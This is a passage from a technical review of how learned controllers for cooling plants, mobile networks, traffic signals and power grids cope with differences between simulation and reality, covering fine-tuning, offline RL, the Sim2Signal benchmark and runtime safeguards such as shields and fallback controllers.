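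*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of hotel cooling that looked up similar moments in the building's records. Because the old controller opened the chilled-water valve when a room was hot, the simulator on some units reproduced the correlation between hot rooms and open valves instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, whereas in the raw data it rose. The team first patched the simulator with physical rules and later abandoned it.

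### Fine-tuning and what it can erase

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network on new data, usually in small steps. It works well when the live data cover the decisions the controller will have to make, but it can make the controller worse when they do not.

Let x be the change in some setting from its default, and suppose that the simulator has taught a model that

throughput = 100 + 8x − 2x²

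in Mb/s. The best setting is x = 2. All the live records come from x = 1, where the simulator predicts 106 Mb/s but the network delivers 91. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to the number it multiplies, and at x = 1 those numbers (1, x and x²) are all 1. The error of 15 is therefore split equally between the three coefficients, and the model becomes 95 + 3x − 7x².

| Model | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 2 |
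|---|---|---|
| From the simulator | 106 | 108 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 91 | 73 |
| After changing only the constant | 91 | 93 |

Both adapted models fit the live records perfectly. The fine-tuned model predicts that moving to x = 2, a setting nobody has tried, would lower throughput by 18 Mb/s. Changing only the constant keeps the response to x learned in the simulator. That response may be wrong for this site, and records from x = 1 can't be used to check it. One cautious trial at x = 1.5 would help, because the fine-tuned model predicts 84 Mb/s there and the other model predicts 92.5 Mb/s.

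Training a neural network on live data reduces its error on inputs like those in the data but does not constrain its output elsewhere. The network can therefore lose what it learned in simulation, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can limit it by mixing simulated samples into the live ones, freezing part of the network, or penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most in simulation.

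Longer training in the simulator does not reliably protect against the sim-to-real gap. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources* (2026) tested controllers that first imitate demonstrations and then learn online. Adding 3,000 simulated episodes between these stages improved both the starting performance and the final result, but according to the paper, too many episodes can overfit the controller to the simulator and hinder the online stage.

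### Samsung's twin and field trial

Song and colleagues use a model to predict a network's performance from its current state and settings, then search for the settings with the best predicted performance. They aim to keep the simulated effect of the settings on performance while adapting the rest of the model.

The simulated data come from RealTraceNet, a digital twin that connects real base-station equipment to software phones. It generates radio channels with the 3GPP statistical model, using path gains, delays and angles that the Sionna ray tracer estimates for the site. The team calibrated the materials in the ray tracer against SINR reports from phones and operating data from base stations. A generative neural network produces the users' movements from data such as geography and population, and the team trained it to reduce the difference between simulated and live network data.

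Song and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 samples from the twin, then adapted it with 100,000 from the commercial network. The two sets were only about 39% similar, by a measure they do not define. The method assumes that, in similar conditions, changing a setting moves performance in the same direction and in a similar pattern in the twin and the commercial network, even if the absolute values differ. They do not specify which parts of the model they held fixed to preserve that pattern.

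| Training data | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Twin only | 31.0% |
| Live network only | 12.8% |
| Twin, then live network | 13.0% |

Adaptation with live data improved the twin-trained model, but left it no more accurate than a model trained only on live data. Song and colleagues point out that the live-only model was trained on the full live data set, and they expect the twin to help more where live data are scarce. Repeating the comparison with 1,000 or 10,000 live samples would test this.

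The reason for having a twin is to predict the effects of untried settings. Live records contain few settings like these, so an average error is also a poor measure of how well the twin predicts them. A better test would hold back all the records with the most unusual settings, train the models on the rest and compare them on the held-back records.

The team then let the model choose settings for a commercial network in three areas. Downlink throughput, the data rate towards users' phones, rose by 7.3% in the metropolitan area, 10.5% in the urban one and 12.5% in the suburban one. Overall it rose from 131.96 to 141.56 Mb/s, a gain of about 7.3%, although the study reports 7.36%. The overall gain is close to the lowest of the three, which suggests that the metropolitan area dominated the average or that the mix of traffic changed between the two measurements.

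The second possibility matters because the study describes no control group. It also does not give the length of the trial, the number of base stations or the period covered by the "before" figure. Throughput per user rises when fewer people share a cell, so a quieter month could produce a gain of this size with no change in settings. The trial shows that the model's choices did not cause an obvious collapse in throughput, and it is consistent with a real improvement. Leaving some similar cells unchanged, or alternating old and new settings by the week, would have made the evidence much stronger.

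Samsung (2026) has since announced a larger trial with the Japanese operator KDDI, which ran for several months across hundreds of cells in and around Tokyo. Downlink throughput rose by 52% in the best case. Samsung credits the varied live conditions with training the model, so the result can't be counted as evidence for the twin. The disclosed figures cover only downlink throughput (RCR Wireless, 2026), not delay, dropped calls or failed handovers between cells, which would matter more for a safety service.

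### Correcting the simulator

Live data can also repair the simulator, in which the controller then trains again. The simplest way is to run the simulator on recorded states and actions and fit a model to its errors:

corrected next state = simulated next state + learned difference

Where there are few records from the live system, it is sensible to shrink the learned difference between it and the simulator towards zero, so that the engineer uses the original simulator instead of an unreliable extrapolation.

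Grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, changes the action instead. The simulator still computes the next state itself, so its queues, positions and signal levels remain consistent with one another. The method needs two models. A *forward model*, trained on live data, predicts the next state from the current state and action. An *inverse model*, trained on data from the simulator, finds the action that leads from one given state to another. Together they replace the controller's action a in state s with

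grounded action = inverse(s, forward(s, a))

Suppose that a phone's SINR is 12 dB and the controller requests 3 dB more power. In the simulator, the SINR would rise by 3 dB. On the live network it rises by only 2 dB, because neighbouring cells raise their power in response. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The forward model predicts the live result, an SINR of 14 dB.
2. The inverse model finds the action that takes the simulated SINR from 12 to 14 dB, which is 2 dB more power.
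3. The simulator applies 2 dB and arrives at 14 dB.
4. The training algorithm credits this result to the request for 3 dB.

The controller thus learns what effect its requests have on the live network. As it improves, it reaches new states for which the forward model has no data. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) therefore collects live data, refits the forward model and trains the controller in simulation, repeating this cycle as long as live performance improves. It also trains the action transformation with RL, instead of building it from two separately trained models.

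The basic version handles random effects poorly because its forward model predicts a single next state. If a neighbouring cell switches on and off at random and the SINR is either 10 or 20 dB, the model predicts about 15 dB, which never occurs. The stochastic version from 2020 predicts a probability distribution and draws from it. The simulator may also have no action with the required effect. If a passing lorry cuts the live SINR by 15 dB, a simulated power change of at most 3 dB can't reproduce that drop. The forward model, like any model fitted to the operator's records, can also fail to separate the effect of an action from that of load.

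Traffic researchers have adapted the method to signal control. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) accounts for the forward model's uncertainty, and *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (2025) extends the method to several controllers acting at once.

Meta-learning does most of the work before release. One common version looks for starting weights θ that minimize the average, over many simulated networks i, of

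lossᵢ(θ − α∇lossᵢ(θ))

where α is the size of a training step. The formula scores the weights after one step of adaptation to each network, not as they stand, so training favours weights that a few live samples can improve quickly. Other designs adapt without changing any weights. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller, for instance, includes a small network that summarizes the last twenty states, actions and rewards of each cooling unit. Either way, the controller learns to adapt only to the kinds of difference that the training simulators contain.

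### Offline RL

Offline RL trains a controller only on recorded data. Its main difficulty is that the estimated returns of untried actions can be badly wrong, and ordinary RL picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose ten settings all have a true return of 50. The records cover two of them well. For the other eight, the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of eight such errors averages 14, so the algorithm will usually choose an untried setting and expect a return of about 64. It then uses this inflated figure to estimate the returns of earlier states, which spreads the error. Trying the setting on a live system would soon correct the estimate, but an offline algorithm cannot try it.

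The remedies all make the controller distrust what it has no data on. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) describes conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalizes high estimates for actions outside the records. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that resemble recorded ones. A third method looks for the controller π that maximizes

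λ × estimated return of π(s) − (π(s) − recorded action)²

As λ grows, the controller shifts from mostly imitating the old one to relying mostly on its own estimates. Every such method gives up some possible improvement for safety, and the right balance depends on how varied the records are.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (2024) applies the first two remedies to choosing the MCS in 5G. Its training records came from an RL controller that had already learned the task. An operator would instead have records from OLLA, which chooses a narrower range of schemes in any given condition, so the problem would be harder in practice.

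Ali and colleagues tested a learning controller by replaying sixty days of hotel records to it. The first version did not have enough protection. Its estimated returns reached the limit that the designers had set, and its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the existing controller. The later version adds a penalty for departing from the existing controller and ties the estimates to returns in the records.

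### Evidence from buildings and data centers

Cooling is the natural place to try learning from plant records. An accurate simulator of a particular building is expensive to build, while sensors already log the building's temperatures and energy use. The new controller also has minutes to compute each action, and the old controller can take over before a room overheats.

In 2016 Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centers by up to 40%. This is the field's most famous figure, but it is weak evidence. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics pointed to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that double-digit savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may not indicate what another operator can expect.

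In 2022, Luo and colleagues reported trials with a much better design. Every five minutes, their controller chose up to 12 settings for a plant that chills water for air conditioning. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, and a group of neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded candidates likely to break a limit, then chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and a penalty for differences between the networks' predictions. For some decisions it explored instead, favouring candidates for which the predictions differed.

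The trials lasted three months at each of two sites. The new controller and the old rule-based one alternated days so that both ran in similar weather. The team dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 9% at a university campus and 13% at a mixed-use building with shops, homes and a clinic. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, which made it harder to beat.

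The new controller broke some limits, about as often as the old one did. Some of those limits were tighter than the building needed, and the team relaxed them during the trial. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and the controller has fewer options. The savings also grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed, but a trial over one season can't separate their effects.

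In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later trained a controller entirely on records from a commercial data center in China. The records covered 20 months in one server room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in another (about 140,000). The team built known physics into the model, such as which cooling units affect which sensors, and kept the controller's actions close to the recorded ones. The operator first let the controller run four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them.

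In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the cooling units used 14–21% less energy per unit of server energy than they did under the conventional controllers. The air supplied to the servers never exceeded its 25 °C limit.

The energy figures come from a weaker comparison than Luo and colleagues used, because the team matched periods with similar server load but did not randomize or alternate the controllers. The largest saving, 21%, compares 24 hours in November with two daytime periods in May of about seven hours each. The next largest, 20%, compares about 55 hours around the end of October with the same two May periods. Two other checks compared periods before and after a switch of controller in the same week. They also showed a clear drop, so at least part of the saving is probably real.

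The saving also applies to only a small part of the electricity bill. In the first room, the cooling units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The figures exclude the plant that chills the water, which could have used more energy because the new controller tended to open the water valves further. However, Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water's temperature or the pump speed.

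The researchers tested rival methods on a testbed with 22 servers because temperature violations were unacceptable in the data center. Standard CQL and an earlier RL method saved energy but let the air exceed the limit, which the team had lowered to 22 °C for these tests. Penalizing untried actions is therefore not enough to keep a controller within a temperature limit, which may be close to the recorded conditions.

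Simulator training has also worked in buildings, so learning from records is not the only workable approach, even for cooling. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a test by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a controller on a simple thermal model calibrated with measurements. Over two months in the real building, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

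Other results have not yet been tested on a live plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 4.09% for a data center, measured in the same calibrated twin used to train the controller. The twin's average error in total cooling power was 1.86%. That error may affect the controller and its baseline equally, or it may account for a good part of the reported savings.

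### Deciding when to retrain

Even if a controller fits its site on the first day, the site will change. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when cleaned. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump back after recalibration. Engineers also made several changes during the trial to the software that carries out the controller's commands.

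Luo and colleagues retrained every day, while Zhan and colleagues propose retraining every few months. An operator can also retrain only when there are signs of drift. Throughput and energy use are poor signals of drift because they also change with load and weather. The model's prediction error is a better signal because the model already accounts for load and weather.

A standard method for this, the cumulative sum, adds up the excess error:

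new sum = max(0, old sum + today's error − normal error − allowance)

Suppose a model normally predicts SINR with an average error of 1 dB, the allowance is 0.25 dB, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 2 dB. One day with an error of 2.5 dB raises the sum from zero to 1.25 dB, and five normal days bring it back to zero. If the error rises to 1.75 dB and stays there, the sum grows by 0.5 dB a day and triggers the alarm on the fourth day.

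After an alarm, engineers should look for the cause before retraining the controller. If a technician has recalibrated a sensor, the data from before and after describe two different systems, so it is better to correct or discard the old readings before training. If a sensor has failed, retraining teaches the controller to rely on faulty readings.

A controller that keeps learning without waiting for an alarm needs automatic protection against such data. In Ali and colleagues' hotel system, a separate temperature-forecasting model learns from every five-minute reading. It rejects impossible values and limits how far one reading can move its weights. In a replay of 18 months of records, its average error for the main air-handling units was 0.38 °C without separate retraining. The valve controller learns only at night. The system scores each new version on data from Sundays held back from training,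 puts it into service if it passes, and keeps the old file so staff can restore it. Sundays in a hotel may differ from weekdays, so a wider choice of test days would be safer. As of November 2026, the valve controller had run only in shadow mode, where the system logs its decisions without carrying them out, so its effect on comfort and energy is unknown.

### Learning from the controller's own decisions

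Once a controller is in service, most new data comes from its own choices. Suppose a link-adaptation controller wrongly predicts that the densest modulation schemes will fail in a certain street. It stops using them, so the new data includes no cases where they work, and retraining on that data reinforces the error.

Deliberate exploration breaks this circle, but how quickly it produces data depends on how often the system makes decisions. A busy cell that sends 1,000 blocks a second and explores in 1% of them gets ten trials a second, while a cooling plant that decides every five minutes and explores at the same rate gets about three a day. The radio operator can also limit exploration to ordinary broadband and exclude vehicle messages. The controller should log which choices were exploratory and how likely each one was, because whoever retrains the model later will need both.

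With enough exploration, the new controller's data can be better for training a model than the old controller's. Luo and colleagues reduced their model's inputs, but it still could not learn how the number of running water pumps affected energy use. They suspect that the old controller had tied the number of pumps so closely to other conditions that the model could not separate the effects. They solved the problem by training only on the new controller's data, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

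Small updates can also add up to a large change in the controller. A rule that keeps each new version within one percentage point of the last still allows a change of 30 points in a month. One of Ali and colleagues' criteria for their four-week test is therefore that the typical decision should stay within five points of the original controller's.

Data collected under the new controller can also distort the measurement of its benefit. To estimate savings, Ali and colleagues predict how much energy the hotel would have used under the old controller, using a model fitted only to days when that controller was running. On 46 such days held out from fitting, the model's predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered energy. But the hotel changes over time. In December 2025 it used 26% more energy than a year earlier for a comparable peak in outdoor heat and humidity, and over a 43-day test period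 the model's bias was 7.85%, which is larger than many of the savings such controllers are supposed to deliver. Adding newer days under the old controller to the fitting data cut the error in total energy on a later test period from 6.05% to 1.38%. Updating the model this way requires the operator to run the old controller again on some days.

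## Choosing a remedy for each mismatch, with traffic signals as the test case

The evidence for the remedies so far comes from different machines, each with its own controller, data and baseline, so we can't tell from it which remedy suits which mismatch. For traffic signals, Al Rafi and colleagues compared 18 remedies under the same rules in their benchmark, Sim2Signal, introducing one mismatch at a time.

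The "real" roads in these tests are also simulated. Controllers train in CityFlow, a fast traffic simulator, and then run in SUMO, a more detailed one. The tests rank remedies for mismatches that the researchers designed, but an actual street may combine several of these mismatches or have different ones.

### How the benchmark works

A signal controller chooses the phase, the set of movements that have a green light together. The benchmark uses two RL controllers. DQN estimates the return of each phase, and PressLight is designed to balance the queues entering and leaving each junction. The ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each city has one network with a single junction and one with 3 to 16 junctions.

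Before adding any mismatch, the team adjusted the simulated vehicles until each trained controller gave nearly the same average travel time in both simulators. The remaining differences were between 0.3 and 19 seconds. The team then changed only the SUMO side, in 33 ways:

- Observation (16 settings): noisy vehicle counts, detectors stuck at zero, detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres before the stop line, and mixtures of these.
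- Action (9 settings): lights that change 20 to 60 seconds after the request, or signal rules that forbid some changes.
- Transition (4 settings): lightly and heavily loaded vehicles, rain and snow.
- Reward (4 settings): a hidden goal that stresses efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness.

Every remedy starts from the same trained controller and may use up to 300 more episodes of one hour each, at most 100 of them in SUMO. On a real street, 100 hours of trials would take 50 weekdays at two rush hours a day. Except for the reward settings, the score is

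loss = average travel time in SUMO − average travel time in CityFlow

Each remedy's score is the average of its five best evaluations, while direct transfer gets a single evaluation. This favours the remedies, so a narrow win for one of them is weak evidence that it beats direct transfer. All runs also used the same random seed.

The table gives median losses in seconds for the DQN controller, calculated from the paper's appendix across all networks and settings of each kind.

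| Mismatch | No remedy | Best remedy | Worst remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signal changes | 466 | 60 (predict through pending requests) | 350 (train under the delay) |
| Short detection zones | 322 | 54 (reconstruct the readings) | 169 (one of the methods that learn to ignore faults) |
| Noisy counts | 102 | 30 (reconstruct the readings) | 60 (domain randomization) |
| Different driving | 76 | 43 (estimate driving parameters) | 73 (basic grounded action transformation) |
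| Dead detectors | 69 | 101 (one of the methods that learn to ignore faults) | 265 (domain randomization) |
| Forbidden changes | 61 | 28 (domain randomization with a shield) | 38 (domain randomization alone) |

The size of a loss is a poor guide to how much of it a remedy can recover. Late signal changes caused the largest losses, and prediction removed 87% of the median loss. Dead detectors caused much smaller losses, but every remedy increased the median loss.

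### Late signal changes

At many junctions a countdown runs before the lights change, so a requested phase starts late. Suppose two roads cross, and every 10 seconds a controller requests green for the road with the longer queue. Each request takes effect 20 seconds later. A green light lets one car leave every 2 seconds. A car arrives every 5 seconds on the east–west road and every 10 seconds on the north–south road. The east–west road has green, and earlier requests will keep it green for the next 20 seconds.

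At the start, 10 cars are waiting on the east–west road and 8 on the north–south road, so the controller requests green for east–west. By the time this request takes effect, the east–west queue has shrunk to 4 (10 + 4 arrivals − 10 departures) and the north–south queue has grown to 10, so the road with the shorter queue gets the green. A controller that predicts the queues 20 seconds ahead requests green for north–south instead.

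| Time (s) | Green without prediction | Queues, E–W / N–S | Green with prediction | Queues, E–W / N–S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E–W | 10 / 8 | E–W | 10 / 8 |
| 20 | E–W | 4 / 10 | N–S | 4 / 10 |
| 30 | N–S | 1 / 11 | N–S | 6 / 6 |
| 40 | N–S | 3 / 7 | E–W | 8 / 2 |
| 50 | N–S | 5 / 3 | E–W | 5 / 3 |
| 60 | N–S | 7 / 0 | N–S | 2 / 4 |
| 70 | E–W | 9 / 0 | E–W | 4 / 0 |

Without prediction, the north–south light stays green for more than 12 seconds after its queue has cleared, while the other queue grows to nine cars.

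Training under the delay does not solve this problem if the controller still receives only the current queues. Suppose the queues are again 10 and 8, but earlier requests are about to give the north–south road the next 20 seconds of green. The queues will then become 14 and 0, and the right request is east–west. The same queues can therefore require opposite requests, depending on which requests are already pending.

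The benchmark results fit this explanation. Oblivious-Q, which trains under the delay but acts on the current observation, had a median loss of 350 seconds. A controller with the same amount of extra training and no delay lost 341 seconds, so training under the delay brought no measurable benefit. Delayed-Q, which steps a learned traffic model through each pending request, lost only 60 seconds. PRLight, which predicts the later traffic in one step, lost 61 seconds. Both assumed a delay of 20 seconds, even when the true delay was 60.

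Prediction did not work everywhere. At the single Hangzhou junction, Delayed-Q reduced the loss caused by a 20-second delay only from 243 to 213 seconds. Delayed-Q also did worse there than Oblivious-Q when PressLight was the base controller.

Delayed actions are easier to handle in link adaptation. A base station may also apply a modulation and coding scheme several slots after choosing it, but its pending choices do not change the radio channel, so it only has to predict the channel.

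### Forbidden signal changes

Under the benchmark's stricter signal rules, SUMO ignores requests for about 43% of the possible phase changes, while CityFlow allows them all. At the single Tempe junction, under one of these rule sets, the DQN controller made 255 forbidden requests in an hour. Average travel time rose from 143 seconds in CityFlow to 1,007 in SUMO.

For this mismatch, domain randomization means training with a different random set of rules in each episode. This reduced the median loss from 61 to 38 seconds. Adding a shield, which replaces a forbidden request with the best-scoring permitted one, reduced it further to 28 seconds, the best result.

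This is an exception in the benchmark, where the best remedies generally estimate what has changed. A likely reason is that the shield already has the junction's exact rules, so nothing needs estimating. But under one rule set on the 16-signal Tempe network, adding the shield raised the loss from 72 to 136 seconds.

### Noisy, short-sighted and dead detectors

Reconstruction uses a neural network to estimate the true vehicle counts from faulty readings, and the controller uses those estimates as its input. Four alternatives compress the readings into a code that should stay the same when the fault changes, and the controller learns from that code. With noisy counts, the median loss was 30 seconds for reconstruction and 36 to 43 seconds for the alternatives. With short detection zones, it was 54 seconds for reconstruction and 64 to 169 seconds for the alternatives.

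The experiments do not establish why, but a code that ignores faults can also discard useful information. If noise often turns a count of 8 into 12, a code that treats the two readings as equal also hides the difference between real queues of 8 and 12 cars. An estimate of the count keeps that difference, even if it is sometimes wrong. But reconstruction did worse than domain randomization on the large Tempe network with 10-metre detection zones, where it lost 437 seconds compared with 327.

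Dead detectors are harder because a reading of zero may be correct. Suppose that a fifth of lanes are empty at any moment and a quarter of detectors are stuck at zero. The probability that a zero comes from a broken detector is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 62.5%

If only 5% of detectors are broken, the probability is 21%. A network that learned to fill in zeros at the higher failure rate will estimate queues that don't exist at the lower rate. The benchmark trained its remedies at failure rates of 10% to 30% but tested them at 5%, 20%, 50% and 70%. This difference may explain some of the bad results, although the paper does not test that.

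In 17 of the 40 combinations of network and failure rate, the DQN controller had longer travel times with every one of the six remedies than with none. Reconstruction beat direct transfer in only 18. The exact counts depend partly on luck, because a single random draw decided which detectors broke. At four of the five single junctions, failure rates of 5% and 20% gave identical travel times under direct transfer, which suggests that the same detectors broke in both tests.

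The benchmark also includes a fixed-time plan, which gives each phase 30 seconds in turn and uses no detectors. It beat the uncorrected DQN controller on one of the ten networks when 5% of detectors were broken, on three at 20%, on six at 50% and on nine at 70%. Max-pressure control is a conventional rule that serves the phase with the greatest difference between incoming and outgoing queues. It also needs detectors, so it is not a safe fallback. On the Cologne network with three junctions, average travel time under max-pressure control rose to 1,257 seconds when 5% of detectors were broken, compared with 169 seconds under the fixed-time plan.

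### Different driving and weather

For changes in driving, the best remedy uses the controller's runs in SUMO to estimate five parameters of the SUMO vehicles, such as acceleration and following distance. It then retrains the controller in CityFlow with values drawn from the estimate, and repeats the process as more data arrive. Its median loss was 43 seconds. Domain randomization over the same parameters lost 46 seconds but used no SUMO data, so it is the easier remedy to try first.

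Basic grounded action transformation alters actions in the simulator so that they have the effects they would have in SUMO. With this method the loss was 73 seconds, barely less than with direct transfer. With the version that accounts for uncertainty in its predictions, the loss was 58 seconds. The basic version handles random effects poorly, which may explain the difference.

Some of the largest losses depend on which trained controller is used. In rain at the single Bullhead City junction, the DQN controller caused gridlock, and fewer than 100 of about 1,300 vehicles got through in an hour. Its average loss was 2,029 seconds, while PressLight lost 20 seconds in the same rain. After the best remedy in each case, the two controllers' losses were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of all combinations. The collapse of one controller without a remedy is therefore a poor measure of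 how harmful the weather is.

### A hidden goal

Al Rafi and colleagues found no existing remedies for the hidden goals, so they built three. They scored each one by how far it fell short of a reference controller trained on the true goal in SUMO.

Reward inference runs several trial controllers in SUMO and works out the hidden weights from their total scores. Suppose that the score is −(a × queue + b × waiting). One trial has a queue of 4, waiting of 2 and a score of −4. Another has a queue of 2, waiting of 6 and a score of −7. Then

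4a + 2b = 4 and 2a + 6b = 7, so a = 0.5 and b = 1.

When there are more components and the data are imperfect, the method finds the weights by regression. It then retrains the controller in CityFlow with those weights. This works only for quantities that CityFlow can compute, which excludes emissions and near-collisions.

Reward inference was the only one of the three methods that improved on direct transfer overall, but the comparison favored it, because it keeps the original controller as a candidate and so can never do worse. The other two methods have no such fallback. With DQN, reward inference found a better controller in 24 of 40 cases. With PressLight it did so in 18, all at single junctions.

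A better score can also mean worse traffic. Under the safety goal, the reference controller at the single Cologne junction let through 1,001 vehicles in an hour, compared with 1,994 under direct transfer, and the average travel time rose from 55 to 371 seconds. The safety score improved because stopped cars rarely have near-collisions. At the single Ingolstadt junction, reward inference improved the safety score similarly, and travel time rose from 36 to 155 seconds. The fairness goal had a similar fault at first, because gridlock delays everyone equally, and the team fixed it by adding a penalty for waiting. A road authority that uses reward inference should therefore also set a minimum number of vehicles served.

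### Quiet junctions

Congested networks generally lost the most and gained the most from remedies, although the single Tempe junction was busy and often lost little. The single Ingolstadt junction had the lightest traffic, with an average travel time of 30 seconds in CityFlow. When its detectors covered only 10 to 100 metres, direct transfer lost 6 to 7 seconds. The two simulators already differed by 5.8 seconds without any mismatch, so a remedy could recover almost nothing. Domain randomization raised the loss to between 61 and 124 seconds.

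Delay was an exception even at this junction. A 20-second delay caused a loss of 108 seconds, which Delayed-Q reduced to 16. An engineer should measure the loss first and leave the controller unchanged if the loss is within the simulator's ordinary error.

### Evidence closer to the street

Many studies of learned signal control compare it with conventional control inside one simulator. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than a fixed-time plan at one junction, and 34.4% less than actuated control, which adjusts green time to the cars it detects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses the full eight-phase structure of American field controllers and reports 11–32% less delay than optimized actuated control. In *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal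 Control* (2021), controllers trained on light, steady traffic outperformed commercial systems even when demand reached five times the training level.

These studies complement Sim2Signal, which keeps demand the same in training and testing. They suggest that a learned controller can handle more traffic than it trained on, but they are not evidence that it would keep its advantage with a late signal or a failed detector.

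Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect simulated traffic to a real signal controller. Al Rafi and colleagues cite one by Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) that uses commercial equipment. Such a test can reveal real delays and rejected requests, but its cars, drivers and weather are still simulated. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) prepared a learned controller for one real site by combining a calibrated digital twin, recorded demand, estimates that allow for faulty detectors and the site's permitted signal programs. Al Rafi and colleagues point out that testing such a system as a whole can't show which component helped.

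A street trial could answer that question if engineers add one remedy at a time and switch between it and the existing control from day to day, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling plants. The trial should also cover pedestrians, whom Sim2Signal leaves out. Sim2Signal's safety measure counts only near-misses between a car and the one ahead, so the paper provides no evidence about the safety of people crossing or of vehicles turning across each other.

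### From symptom to first remedy

The logs should record each requested phase, the phase that ran, the delay between the two, and the raw detector readings. Without these, a late signal and a slow driver both appear only as a longer queue. The last column marks the rows where the benchmark is the only comparative evidence given here.

| Symptom | First remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lights change a steady time after the request, and green continues after the queue has gone | Predict the queues at the moment of change, including the effect of pending requests | Sim2Signal alone |
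| The signal program rejects many requests | Train with varied signal rules and add a shield that holds the site's own rules | Sim2Signal alone |
| Detector counts scatter around manual counts | Reconstruct the true counts | Sim2Signal alone |
| Queues extend beyond the detection zone | Reconstruct the counts, and compare with domain randomization on large networks | Sim2Signal alone |
| A detector reports zero while neighbouring lanes are busy | Repair it, and use a fixed-time plan if many have failed | Sim2Signal alone |
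| Cars start or brake differently from the simulated ones | Randomize the driving parameters, then estimate them from records if the loss remains | Also live particle accelerators, where training with randomized parameters worked |
| Traffic flows well but emissions or fairness are poor | Infer the weights of the true goal, keep the old controller as a candidate and set a minimum for vehicles served | Sim2Signal alone |
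| The loss is no larger than the simulator's ordinary error | Leave the controller unchanged | Sim2Signal alone |

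## Limiting what a wrong controller can do, with power grids as the main case

Better training and live data reduce a controller's errors, but some will remain when it goes into service. Engineers can limit the damage with protections that work while the controller runs, though each protection depends on assumptions that may also be wrong.

| Protection | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
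| Hard limits | Software refuses any action outside a fixed range | Every action inside the range is safe, and so is every sequence of them |
| Shield | A model predicts the result of each action, and software replaces those with unsafe predictions | The model and its inputs are accurate enough, and a safe replacement exists |
| Learned correction (residual control) | The controller adds a limited adjustment to the output of a proven rule | The rule still works, and the largest adjustment cannot do serious harm |
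| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Software compares the inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ | Dangerous conditions look unusual |
| Return to the old controller | The old controller takes over after an alarm | The alarm comes in time, and the old controller can cope with the state it inherits |

Hard limits are the simplest safeguard, but small permitted steps can add up, as small updates to a controller do. For example, a generator allowed to change its output by 20 MW every five minutes can change it by 240 MW in an hour.

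A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to consider them together. Suppose that total demand and the flow on a certain power line normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Today demand is 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and the flow is 1.5 below. Neither reading is unusual on its own. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

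Here a and b are the two readings, in standard deviations from their averages. The distance is 6.7, but it would be only 1.5 if both readings were equally far above average. The combination suggests a faulty meter or a change in the grid. This kind of detector still misses a system that produces familiar readings but responds differently to the controller's next action.

### How operators control a power grid

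A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage between substations. Each line can carry only a certain amount of power before it overheats and sags towards the ground. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), operators also have to keep voltages within a safe range and match generation to demand. Power spreads over all the available routes, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. If one line disconnects, its share moves to the others.

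Operators have two main ways to relieve an overloaded line, redispatch and switching. Redispatch means paying power plants to change their output. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024. Switching means disconnecting a line, or splitting a substation by dividing the lines that meet there between two separate conductors, called busbars. It costs almost nothing, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. One real grid in the same study has about 10¹⁹ combinations of three substation changes and two disconnections.

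The usual safeguard is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the failure of any single component.

### A shield on two parallel lines

Suppose two lines, A and B, connect the same two substations and can each carry 100 MW. They now carry 150 MW in total. The controller proposes a switching action that would raise the total to 190 MW. The shield's model assumes that the lines share the power equally and predicts 95 MW on each, so the shield allows the action.

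In reality, line A has the lower impedance and carries 55% of the power, or 104.5 MW. If A overheats and disconnects, all 190 MW moves to B. B then disconnects too, and the power shifts to other routes, where it may overload more lines.

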